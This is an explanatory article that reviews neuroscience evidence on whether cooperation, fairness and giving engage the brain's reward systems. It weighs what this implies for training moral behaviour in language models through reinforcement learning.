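# The neuroscience of prosocial reward and what it implies for training moral behaviour in AI

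## What do reward and reinforcement mean in brains and in machines?

Prosocial behaviour is any action that benefits someone else, whatever the motive. Examples include giving money to a stranger and cooperating in a game where cheating would pay more. Brain scans show that regions which respond to food and money often respond to these acts too. Some illnesses and injuries that impair the brain's handling of reward also change how people treat others. Both findings support the old idea that people become good because they are rewarded for good conduct and punished for bad.

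AI companies rely on reinforcement learning to make language models behave well. In reinforcement learning, a person or machine learns what to do from the rewards and punishments that follow its actions. Human morality would be an impressive precedent for this method if it came about mostly in the same way. Judging whether it did requires care with the word "reward", because the everyday word covers several things that are separate in learning theory.

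### Reward, expectation and error

In that theory, a reward is a signal inside a learner that strengthens whatever led to it. Coins, biscuits and praise count as rewards only to the extent that they cause this signal, and the same biscuit may cause a strong signal in a hungry child and none in a full one. The definition does not require pleasure. Reward and pleasure often occur together in people, but a program that learns chess by reinforcement also has reward, and we need not assume that it enjoys anything.

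The reward function is the rule that determines which situations produce reward, and how much. For a chess program, it may be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. An animal's reward function is far more complex, and much of it comes from evolution. Learning changes what the learner does to get reward but, in the simplest case, doesn't change the reward function.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the scientific study of learning from reward to Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who watched cats solve puzzles by trial and error, without being shown the solution. His law of effect holds that actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely and actions with unpleasant outcomes less likely. Reward measures how good the attempted action was but doesn't reveal whether a better one existed, so the learner has to try different actions,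 and it can't be rewarded for an action it never tries. A demonstration shows the right action regardless of what the learner did before. Children and language models both receive rewards as well as demonstrations.

Thorndike's law leaves open how much an action gains each time. The standard answer comes from a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, and it turns on the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the rule in this form:

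new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

"Value" here is the learner's current expectation of reward from an action or a cue. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error by which the value changes. Suppose someone expects 0.5 from pressing a button, has a learning rate of 0.2, and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. A second reward of 1 produces a smaller error, 0.4, and raises the value to 0.68. If the second press had earned nothing, the error would have been −0.6 and the value would have fallen to 0.48.

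The learning rate also determines how long past outcomes affect the learner's estimate of value. At a rate of 0.9, the latest outcome supplies 90 per cent of the new estimate and the one before it only 9 per cent, so two bad results almost erase the effect of a long run of good ones. At 0.2, the last three outcomes contribute 20, 16 and about 13 per cent, starting with the most recent, and outcomes from many trials ago still have some effect. A high learning rate therefore helps the learner adapt when the world changes, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance results.

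Under this rule, an animal learns nothing from a fully expected reward. Leon Kamin had already shown this in rats in the late 1960s. Once a rat had thoroughly learned that one cue predicted an outcome, Kamin added a second cue. The rat learned little or nothing about the second cue, though the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The update rule explains it, which closeness in time alone cannot. The first cue already predicts the outcome, so the error is zero, and the update is therefore zero at any learning rate.

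In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to run moment by moment, a method called temporal difference learning. The value of a situation now includes the rewards the learner expects later, discounted for delay. A cue that reliably precedes reward therefore gains value, and when it appears unexpectedly it produces a positive error, which can reinforce whatever came before it. A parent's smile that often precedes food or comfort could become reinforcing in this way, which would let a theory of morality that starts from food and comfort also explain why approval is rewarding.

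Model-free learning stores a value for an action based on its past results, as in the button example. Model-based learning predicts an action's results from knowledge of how the world works, so new information can change a choice before the learner has tried anything. A laboratory game called the two-step task distinguishes the two kinds of learning.

To apply this to people, researchers commonly use a game with two pictures, one of which pays off more often than the other. The participant learns by trial and error which is better. A second formula turns the difference between the two learned values into a probability of choosing each picture, using one number for how erratic the person's choices are. A computer then searches for the learning rate and the erraticness that make the participant's actual choices most likely. Researchers use these to calculate a value and a prediction error for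 every trial. In the prosocial version, the participant still chooses, but somebody else gets the winnings.

### Dopamine, the ventral striatum and the vmPFC

In the mid-1990s, researchers linked the theory to dopamine, a chemical messenger. Most of the neurons that release it are in the midbrain, near the top of the brainstem. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that most of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaque monkeys, between 55 and 80 per cent depending on the experiment, behaved much like a prediction error. They fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came. Later work tested whether this activity causes learning. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats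 during a blocking experiment. The artificial burst of dopamine substituted for the missing surprise, and the rats learned about the second cue, which blocking normally prevents.

Many of these neurons send their fibres to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards and prediction errors. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge pooled 93 brain-imaging studies that used the term "prediction error" and found that the ventral striatum was the most consistently active region. It responds to errors about both money and social outcomes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), behind the forehead, tracks the value of options and outcomes, while the ventral striatum tracks how far outcomes depart from expectation, though the division is not clean. Researchers link the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex (sgACC), which lies within or borders the vmPFC, to learning and giving for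 others' benefit. The temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up behind the forehead, become active when people work out what others think or intend.

Researchers now dispute how well the prediction-error account fits dopamine. A 2025 paper on rats, *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, reported dopamine responses when one neutral cue followed another in an unfamiliar order, with no reward at stake. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice learned a cue in about 9 pairings when trials were ten minutes apart, compared with 94 when they were one minute apart, a ratio the standard model does not predict. Burke and colleagues propose that learning runs backwards, from each reward to the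 cues that preceded it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends that proposal against an experiment that seemed to favour forward prediction.

Studies of helping use the update rule mainly to describe people's choices, and it can describe them well whether or not dopamine carries the prediction error. However, we can no longer safely assume that dopamine release means something rewarding happened.

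### What functional MRI measures

Nearly all the evidence from healthy people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows in, and the scanner can detect the change because blood with oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood without it. The signal lags neural activity by a few seconds. Each point of the image covers a cube a few millimetres across, which contains a vast number of neurons, some of which may be firing more while others fire less.

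The older way to use the method is subtraction, which compares, for example, average activity while people see faces with average activity while they see houses. The newer way is to look for regions whose signal rises and falls with the values or errors calculated for each trial, as described above. The two can give different results. Subtraction had shown the front of the brain's midline responding more to oneself than to others, which led some researchers to treat that area as a site of self-representation. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge report that the trial-by-trial method found the lower part of the same area tracking what people learned about themselves, a friend and a stranger in parallel.

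Broad evidence supports the central claim that activity in certain brain regions follows value. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with a total of 3,857 participants. In the vmPFC and the front part of the ventral striatum, a higher signal mostly went with a more valued option or outcome. This held both when people were choosing and when they received the result, for money as well as for basic goods such as food and drink. In other regions, such as the anterior insula (a fold of cortex at the side of the brain), the signal rose with value in some studies and fell in others. Bartra and colleagues suspect that these regions respond to anything arousing or important, good or bad. In a study that offers only gains, such a response looks the same as a response to value. Their method measures how consistently studies report the same location,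 not how large the effects are. Half the studies had 17 participants or fewer.

Reasoning in the opposite direction, from brain activity to experience, is harder to justify. Bartra and colleagues excluded results that relied on it from their collection, and gave an experiment on looking at faces as an example. The researchers in that experiment used the response of the ventral striatum to conclude that the reward of seeing an attractive face depends on where the face is looking. This assumes that the ventral striatum responds to reward and little else.

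The same caution applies to studies of generosity. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge doubt that a ventral striatum response during charitable giving shows the satisfaction from giving that economists call warm glow. The region follows prediction errors in both social and non-social tasks, so they think its activity fits a general-purpose learning mechanism better than a measure of how rewarding it is to help. Settling the question would take behavioural evidence, such as what people will give up for the chance to help, as well as brain images.

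### How a language model is trained

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the weights in stages. In the first stage, the network reads an enormous amount of writing and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes the result as a model that only continues the text and "does not answer you". Given a question, it may well add three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Even so, it has already learned a great deal, including what people have written about honesty, cruelty and promises.

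Developers next train the model to imitate examples of good responses to requests, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. Imitation has limits because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, qualities such as safety, politeness and tone are hard to specify as one correct response. There are many polite ways to decline an invitation, for example. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer.

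The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. In the classic version, the grader is a second network called a reward model. People compare several answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences. It can then score millions of answers that no person will read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this method for the success of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models without such training. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting version. The grader may also be another language model, which costs less than human judges but may pass on its own biases.

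A simple program can grade some tasks, for example by checking whether a sum is right or whether computer code runs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only such checks in the final stage of training the language model Mellum 2, so that errors in a reward model could not distort the training. This was possible because every task in the data had an answer that a program could verify. No program can check kindness in this way, so any attempt to train it by reinforcement needs a grader that makes judgements, and the model learns from those judgements, including the mistaken ones.

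Mellum 2's training used a variant of GRPO, which resembles the update rule in one respect. It measures each answer's score against the average score of other answers to the same request. An answer that scores no better than average is not reinforced, much as a rat learns nothing from a reward it fully expected.

The differences are at least as important. The button-presser in the earlier example stored an expectation of reward and used it to choose. In the language model, the score directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour, and the model need not contain any expectation of reward or wish for it. Another difference is that a person's reward function is part of the brain, and events reinforce behaviour only through it, so a parent's praise works only on a child whose brain responds to praise. For a language model, the developers supply the scores from outside, and the scores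 change the weights whatever the model is like.

### Three accounts of how people become moral

According to the external reinforcement account, people become moral mainly because others reward and punish them. A child learns to value sharing when a parent smiles at it, and to value hitting less when it leads to losing a toy. Repeated over a childhood, this would produce an adult who shares and does not hit. If the account is right, people with different histories of reward should behave differently, and their conduct should shift when the payoffs shift and fade once nobody rewards or punishes it. Under the update rule with a learning rate of 0.2, for example, a value of 1 falls to about 0.1 after ten unrewarded tries. Real learning may be far slower, but decency that lasts for decades among strangers who never return it would require another source of reward.

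According to the inborn reward account, the brain's own reward function contains social terms, and people learn moral motives from them as they learn to like particular foods from an inborn response to sugar. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work is described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, has developed one version, though its details remain largely untested. Evidence for the account would include social preferences that appear in infants before anyone could have trained them and that persist even when training works against them. It would also include people whose brains lack the relevant signals and who fail to acquire moral motives despite an ordinary upbringing.

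According to the teaching and reasoning account, people acquire morality mainly through instruction, imitation, inference and reflection. For example, a child hears that the new boy at school has no friends, understands what that is like, and invites him to play, without ever having been rewarded for such an act. The account gains support when an explanation alone changes conduct, or when people sensibly apply a principle to a case that neither they nor their parents had faced. Learning can certainly happen without reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work by Edward Tolman and others showing that animals pick up associations during free exploration and use them later, when a reward is available.

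Some prediction errors involve no reward, so finding prediction errors in the brain does not show that either reward-based account is correct. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe models in which people learn by watching others, and one of the errors in these models is the difference between what the observer expected another person to do and what that person did. This kind of error is as compatible with the teaching and reasoning account as with the reward-based accounts.

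Some combination of these accounts is almost certainly true. If parents train children with praise, then praise must be reinforcing, either because children are born responsive to it or because they learned to be through its link with other rewards. Birdsong also involves several processes. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. As Asterisk recounts, its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or strays further from it. The bird imitates a teacher, learns by reinforcement, and depends on an inborn disposition to find a good match rewarding, without anyone else rewarding it. So the useful question about human morality is how much each process contributes, and to which parts of it. Someone might learn not to grab through punishment, care about a friend's pain because of an inborn response, and oppose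 slavery because of an argument.

### Prosocial behaviour and moral behaviour

Most experiments test prosocial behaviour, which is behaviour that benefits others. In a typical study, a participant divides money with a stranger or learns which picture earns points for somebody else. Moral behaviour is conduct guided by a sense of what is right. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. Helping a friend hide stolen goods benefits the friend but is not moral. An examiner who fails a weak student, or a witness who gives honest evidence against a colleague, may do the right thing and leave the student or colleague worse off. Much of morality is about not doing things, such as lying, stealing or breaking a promise to someone who would never find out, and games about giving barely test this.

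Results about giving are therefore direct evidence about why people help, but only indirect evidence about why they are moral. They would be stronger evidence about morality if the same processes drove both, which has to be established case by case. Motives are hard to infer from giving alone. A participant who gives away half of ten dollars may think it fair, feel sorry for the other person, or want to look good to the experimenter, who sees the same five-dollar gift in each case.

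## Does the brain treat cooperation, fairness and giving as rewards?

Brain-scanning studies of cooperation, fairness and giving mostly use short games played for money. The payoff of each choice is known, so researchers can compare a kind choice with a selfish one that pays as much or more. If the brain regions that respond to food and money respond more strongly to the kind choice even though it earns less, the participant's winnings can't explain the difference, and the kindness itself is a plausible source of reward. Few experiments rule out other differences between the two choices, and much of the disagreement is about what those differences were.

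### Cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting each other. *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation* (Rilling, Gutman and colleagues, 2002) used a version in which both players earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator nothing. In any single round, defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does, but if both players defect for this reason, each gets $1 instead of $2. Repeating the game changes the calculation because a partner can retaliate. Over 20 rounds, two players who always cooperated would earn $40 each, and two who always defected would earn $20 each.

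Rilling and colleagues scanned 36 women, 19 in one experiment and 17 in another, and compared brain activity after each of the four possible outcomes. Mutual cooperation produced more activity than the average of the other three in the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and a neighbouring part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The ventral striatum responded most to mutual cooperation in 30 of 61 sessions, to mutual defection in 19, and to exploiting a cooperative partner in only 6, although exploitation paid a dollar more than mutual cooperation. The statistical threshold was lenient by today's standards, but the researchers counted only effects that appeared in both experiments.

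Two comparisons help to rule out money as the explanation. In a solitary task, participants picked a square and received a random sum. Earning $2 by cooperating with a person produced more activity in the ventral striatum and vmPFC than winning $2 in the solitary task. In some sessions, the researchers told participants that their partner was a computer. Mutual cooperation with the supposed computer still activated part of the vmPFC, but not the ventral striatum. In the second experiment, the partner was the same computer program throughout, so only the participants' belief about their partner changed.

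Expected future earnings are harder to rule out as an explanation. When Rilling and colleagues interviewed the women afterwards, most described mutual cooperation as the most satisfying outcome. Some disliked exploiting their partner out of guilt, which is a social motive, and others out of self-interest, because they expected the partner to retaliate and cost them money later. A partner's cooperation also raises the earnings a player can expect from the remaining rounds, and under temporal difference learning that rise produces a positive prediction error. The solitary task doesn't control for this, because winning $2 from a random square doesn't help predict the result of the next one.

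In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways*, Rilling, Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people playing a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, so cooperating could not earn them more in later rounds. The signal in the ventral striatum and vmPFC rose when a partner returned the participant's cooperation and fell when the partner did not. However, a cooperator always earns more when the partner also cooperates, so immediate money is again a possible explanation. Together, the two experiments make a purely financial explanation less likely, but neither rules it out on its own.

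Among the 17 women in the second part of the first experiment, those with a stronger striatal response to mutual cooperation were more likely to sustain it, with a correlation of 0.70. We would expect this if the response reinforced cooperation. With only 17 people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Causation might also run the other way, because a woman who expects to keep cooperating has more to gain from a partner who does the same, which could strengthen her response.

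### Fairness

Most imaging research on fairness uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders in industrialised countries reject about half of offers of around 20 per cent of the total.

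Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 responders who received offers for splitting $10. Each participant saw ten offers that supposedly came from people they had just met and an identical set from a computer. Half the offers were even splits, which everyone accepted. Participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when they came from a person than when they came from a computer. Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lies towards the top and side of the forehead and supports self-control and keeping a goal in mind. The insula responded more to unfair offers from a person than to the same offers from a computer, and participants with a stronger insula response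 to unfair offers rejected more of them.

Sanfey and colleagues interpreted the insula activity as anger or disgust. If they were right, their experiment showed that unfair treatment is unpleasant, but not that fair treatment is rewarding, especially as the fair offers were also the largest. In 2008, Golnaz Tabibnia and colleagues separated fairness from the amount offered by varying the total, so that the same amount could be a fair share of a small sum or an unfair share of a large one. Fair offers made people happier than unfair offers of equal value and produced more activity in several reward regions.

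Economists have a simple formula for such preferences. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality in either direction, though not necessarily to the same degree. For the person who is better off, their formula is:

U = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

U (utility) measures how much a person prefers an outcome, and β measures how much they dislike having more than the other person. Suppose someone with $10 can give $2 to a person who has $2, making the split $8 to $4. If β is 0.25, U is 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8 before the gift and 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 7 after it, so they keep the money. If β is 0.6, U rises from 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 to 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6, so they give. Each dollar given costs the giver a dollar but narrows the gap by two dollars, so giving raises U whenever β is above 0.5.

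For the person who is worse off, the penalty is a second number, α, multiplied by how far behind they are. In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts $1 out of $10 is $8 behind, so their utility is 1 − 8α. If they reject the offer, both players get nothing and their utility is 0. A responder whose α is 0.2 would therefore reject $1 (a utility of −0.6) but accept $2 (a utility of 0.8). *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models* (Holper, Burke and colleagues, 2018) found that all participants disliked being behind but differed greatly in their attitude to being ahead. This matters for morality because a dislike of being behind can serve self-interest, whereas a dislike of being ahead can lead people to give things up.

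In 2010, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues tested whether brain activity follows the same pattern. They recruited pairs of strangers, made one of each pair much richer with a large payment, and scanned both while they considered further payments to themselves or to the other. The experimenter supplied the money, so generosity cost the participants nothing. According to the formula, an extra dollar for the richer person raises that person's utility by 1 − β, and a dollar for the poorer person raises it by β. The poorer person's utility rises by 1 + α with a dollar for themselves and falls by α with a dollar for the richer person.

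In the richer participants, reward regions responded more to payments to the other person than to payments to themselves, as the review *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types of Pro-social Behavior* describes. The poorer participants showed the reverse. Another review, *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, places the effect mainly in the ventral striatum and vmPFC. The result is some of the best evidence that these regions respond to fairness, because the richer participants had nothing to gain from the other person's payment. A windfall may also make further money less exciting, which would weaken the response to one's own gains, but that alone could not explain why the regions responded to the other person's gains at all.

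The formula nevertheless fails to predict many choices. It predicts that someone dividing money freely will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and split it equally if β is above 0.5, but many people give an amount in between. It also fails in the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Rejecting an unfair offer loses the responder money and increases the inequality, so the formula predicts that no one will do it. Yet the 15 participants in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* rejected about 45 per cent of unfair offers. The right anterior insula was active when they did so, and the researchers attributed the rejections to emotion, not to a preference for equal outcomes.

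Reward regions also respond to some unequal choices. Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, asked participants to choose between an equal split and an unequal one. The ventral striatum and vmPFC were active when participants chose an unequal split that favoured the other person, although the formula counts this choice as a loss. The anterior insula was active during unequal choices whether they favoured the participant or the other person, so it may respond to departures from a norm as well as to mistreatment.

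Enforcing fairness can also be accompanied by reward-related brain activity. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues published a study of men who had trusted another player with money. If the other player kept everything, the participant could punish him. Sometimes the punishment took money from him, and sometimes it was only symbolic. The researchers measured brain activity with positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Taking money produced more activity than symbolic punishment in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, which helps animals learn which actions lead to rewards. Men with a stronger response there were willing to spend more of their own money on punishing.

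Punishing cheats can benefit a group by deterring others, but it can also be revenge, and the scans don't show the difference. If the brain activity does reflect reward, people can find it rewarding to hurt someone who wronged them as well as to help someone who didn't. Training an AI with social terms in its reward function could therefore make it vindictive as easily as kind.

### Giving

A charity cannot return a favour or retaliate, so donation experiments avoid some of the problems of prisoner's dilemma experiments. In 2006, Jorge Moll and colleagues published an experiment in which 19 people decided anonymously whether to support or oppose real charities, sometimes at a cost to themselves. Donating activated the brain's dopamine-supplied reward regions, as receiving money did. The sgACC and nearby cortex responded to donating in particular, which is one reason researchers study the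 effects of damage there.

In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart compared voluntary gifts with compulsory ones. They gave 19 women $100 each and presented them with a series of transfers to a local food bank. Half were voluntary and half were compulsory, like a tax. The compulsory transfers also produced activity in reward regions, although the women lost money and could take no credit for the gift. Women with stronger responses to the food bank's gains gave more when they had a choice.

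Activity was higher still when the transfer was voluntary. Harbaugh and colleagues took this as evidence of a warm glow from the act of giving itself. A simpler possibility is that people accept the voluntary transfers that seem worthwhile and refuse the rest, whereas compulsory transfers include ones they would have refused. Some of the difference may also arise because making any choice engages the brain more than watching does. The response to compulsory transfers is more informative, because it suggests that people can value a charity's gain even when they did not choose it. It does not show whether people give for the sake of the feeling.

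Other people's generosity affects these responses. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, Díaz-Gutiérrez, Boone and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people (40 women) to divide €50 between themselves and a charity in each of 120 trials. Participants gave €25.66 on average without information about others, €29.36 after learning that others had been generous, and €22.54 after learning that others had been selfish. Activity in the ventral striatum rose more when participants followed a generous norm than when they donated without a norm. Activity there tended to fall among participants who shifted further towards a selfish norm.

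Following a selfish norm did not raise activity in the ventral striatum, even though participants kept more money, so the region doesn't respond only to money. Conformity can't be the whole explanation either, because following a selfish norm is also conforming. Díaz-Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that giving along with others produces a warm glow of its own. The external reinforcement account could explain this, because most people have received approval for generosity and little for meanness. An inborn liking for joining others in acts of kindness could explain it equally well.

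### Combining the studies

Most of these experiments had around 20 participants, so the result of any one of them could be misleading. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019), in *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*, combined 36 studies with 1,150 participants. They separated altruistic giving, where the giver could expect nothing back, from strategic giving, where generosity might benefit the giver. In the 21 altruistic studies, people donated to charity, gave up money to spare someone an electric shock, or played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. The 15 strategic studies used games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

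In both groups, generous choices produced more activity than selfish ones in the vmPFC, the sgACC and the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum. This supports the conclusion of the early experiments with data from a much larger sample. Strategic giving produced more activity in the striatum than altruistic giving did, perhaps because the prospect of repayment adds to the satisfaction of giving. Altruistic giving produced more activity in the sgACC. Within the vmPFC, the response to altruistic giving was strongest towards the back, and the response to strategic giving increased towards the front.

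Some other reward-related regions were more active when people in the altruistic studies kept the money. These included parts of the dorsal striatum and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and in learning about rewards and threats. This complicates any claim that the reward system as a whole responds more to generosity. Different parts of it were more active for different choices, as we might expect when someone wants both to help and to keep the money.

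Another meta-analysis from the same year reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward* (2019) compared 19 experiments on prosocial behaviour (361 participants) with 95 experiments on reward (1,662 participants). Prosocial behaviour activated the insula and parts of the temporal lobe, while reward activated the striatum, thalamus and anterior cingulate cortex, among other regions. The researchers found no significant overlap and concluded that prosocial behaviour and reward are fundamentally different.

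The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn found that the vmPFC was more active during generous choices than during selfish ones, but less active during both kinds of giving than at rest. The vmPFC belongs to a network that is active at rest and becomes less active when a task begins. Researchers will therefore tend to miss the vmPFC if they compare donating with resting, but find it if they compare donating with keeping the money. The meta-analysis that reported separate systems accepted any comparison that directly tested prosocial behaviour, so it could have mixed both kinds of comparison.

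The analyses also used different data. The separate-systems analysis used lists from published papers, which usually include only the locations where an effect passed a statistical threshold. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn obtained complete brain maps, which preserve weaker effects that may add up across studies, for 28 of their 36 studies. They also corrected for missing signal in the lower vmPFC, where air in the nearby sinuses disturbs the scan. A weakness of their sample is that only 51 per cent of the research teams they approached about altruistic studies, and 22 per cent of those with strategic studies, supplied usable maps.

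The separate-systems analysis included 19 experiments, only just above the minimum its researchers considered adequate, so its failure to find overlap is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers accept that prosocial behaviour and reward might overlap at a finer scale, in individual people or neurons. Their result does show that the insula and temporal lobe contribute to helping in ways that a list of reward regions would miss. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn's evidence is better suited to the narrower question of whether reward regions respond more when people give than when they keep.

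The term "prosocial behaviour" covers very different decisions. In 2021, Shawn Rhoads, Jo Cutler and Abigail Marsh sorted the tasks used in this research by features such as the cost to the giver and the chance of repayment. The tasks fell into three clusters, which they called cooperation, equity and altruism, and each was associated with a different pattern of brain activity. Averaging brain activity across all three may therefore not describe any of them well.

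Researchers have not yet settled which tasks count as altruistic. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of brain activity or bodily responses such as heart rate. It defined altruistic motivation as the drive to increase another person's welfare, usually at some cost to oneself. It classified 37 studies as using core altruistic tasks and 8 as using borderline or strategic ones, including Rilling and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. But the core group includes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of words representing values, with no clear cost to anyone. Money was at least part of the cost in 39 of the 45 studies. Far less is known about what happens in the brain when people give up time, comfort or standing for somebody else, as they do in most everyday kindness.

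### Measuring dopamine and serotonin

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, so none of these experiments directly shows how dopamine levels changed. Surgery for Parkinson's disease gives researchers a rare chance to measure dopamine more directly. Some patients are awake while surgeons implant a stimulating electrode deep in the brain, and researchers can briefly insert a thin carbon fibre along the same path. They apply a rapidly changing voltage to the fibre and use the resulting current to estimate the concentrations of dopamine and serotonin, another chemical messenger, ten times a second.

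Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, used this method to record from the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure that contains many dopamine neurons. They studied four patients, each of whom had two operations. In each operation, the patient responded to 60 ultimatum-game offers for splitting $20. A program generated all the offers, but half were presented as coming from various people and half as coming from a computer. Patients accepted 75 per cent of the computer's offers but only 50 per cent of the same offers from people.

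Dopamine was higher overall when patients believed they were dealing with people, but serotonin did not differ. Greater reward does not easily explain the higher dopamine, because the patients rejected more offers from people and reported feeling no better while playing with them. Dopamine also did not differ between offers they accepted and offers they rejected. The higher level may reflect the greater importance of dealing with another person, or a readiness to compete over status, which Batten and colleagues consider a possible motive for rejecting unfair offers.

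The rapid changes after each offer followed a different pattern. Dopamine rose when an offer was better than the previous one and fell when it was worse. An offer of $6 would raise dopamine after $3 and lower it after $9. This resembles the prediction error of a learner with a learning rate of 1, who always expects the next offer to match the last. Serotonin followed the size of the current offer, regardless of earlier ones. Neither pattern depended on whether the offer came from a person or a computer.

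So the fast dopamine signal responded similarly to better offers from people and from computers. This fits a general learning system that handles social and non-social outcomes alike, and gives no sign of an extra reward for fair treatment by a person. But the evidence is thin, because the study had only four patients, all with a disease that destroys dopamine neurons, and they knew they would not receive the money. It could easily have missed a modest difference between people and computers.

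More recent recordings did find such a difference. Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026, *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*) recorded individual neurons while surgical patients played a repeated ultimatum game. Neurons that were probably dopaminergic tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the patient played with people than with a computer. Neurons in the globus pallidus, a nearby structure, showed no significant effect. The two results need not conflict, because the firing of single neurons and the amount of dopamine in the surrounding tissue are different measurements. In both cases, the signal concerned how an offer compared with expectation. A person needs that information to learn what others will do, whether or not fairness is rewarding in itself.

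Drug and diet studies come closer to showing that brain chemistry can change how people respond to unfairness. Batten and colleagues describe experiments in which people rejected almost all unfair offers after a diet that lowered their serotonin, and fewer than usual after taking drugs that raised it. But in the surgical recordings, moment-to-moment serotonin did not predict whether a patient would accept an offer, so serotonin probably affects these decisions over longer periods or in other parts of the brain.

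### What activity in a reward region can show

Concluding that giving was rewarding because the ventral striatum was active is a reverse inference, which means reasoning backwards from brain activity to experience. Bartra and colleagues distrusted this kind of reasoning. The inference is weaker the more often the ventral striatum is active without reward.

What we can conclude from a brain scan depends heavily on what we believed before seeing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region is active in 60 per cent of tasks that involve reward and 20 per cent of tasks that don't. If we initially thought a task had a 50 per cent chance of involving reward, seeing the activity should raise our confidence to 75 per cent. If we started at 20 per cent, the same activity should raise it to only about 43 per cent (0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43).

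Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn regard activity in the nucleus accumbens as moderately strong evidence of a reward process. The inference is less secure for the vmPFC, because researchers interpret its activity in different ways. Those who study giving usually treat it as a sign of value. But *Neural signatures of fairness-related normative decision making in the ultimatum game* (2015), a meta-analysis, grouped the vmPFC with the anterior insula as part of a fast, intuitive response to norm violations that motivates people to punish.

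The inference is safer because stronger striatal responses went with more persistent cooperation in Rilling and colleagues' experiment, more spending on punishment in de Quervain's and more giving in Harbaugh's. These correlations are hard to explain if the activity had nothing to do with motivation. But they don't show that the activity caused the behaviour, or that it was a reward in the sense of a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. To show that, an experiment would have to find that people become more likely to repeat an act because it benefited somebody else.

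Overlap between two activation maps has similar limits as evidence. If giving and receiving money both activate the same spot, they may use the same neurons or different neurons that lie close together. Scans are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities, especially when researchers blur the images to line up different people's brains. *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making* (Ruff and Fehr, 2014) describes the two possibilities as competing theories. In the first, a single circuit values everything on a common scale, using social or non-social information from other regions. In the second, separate circuits that evolved for dealing with other people calculate social value in the same way.

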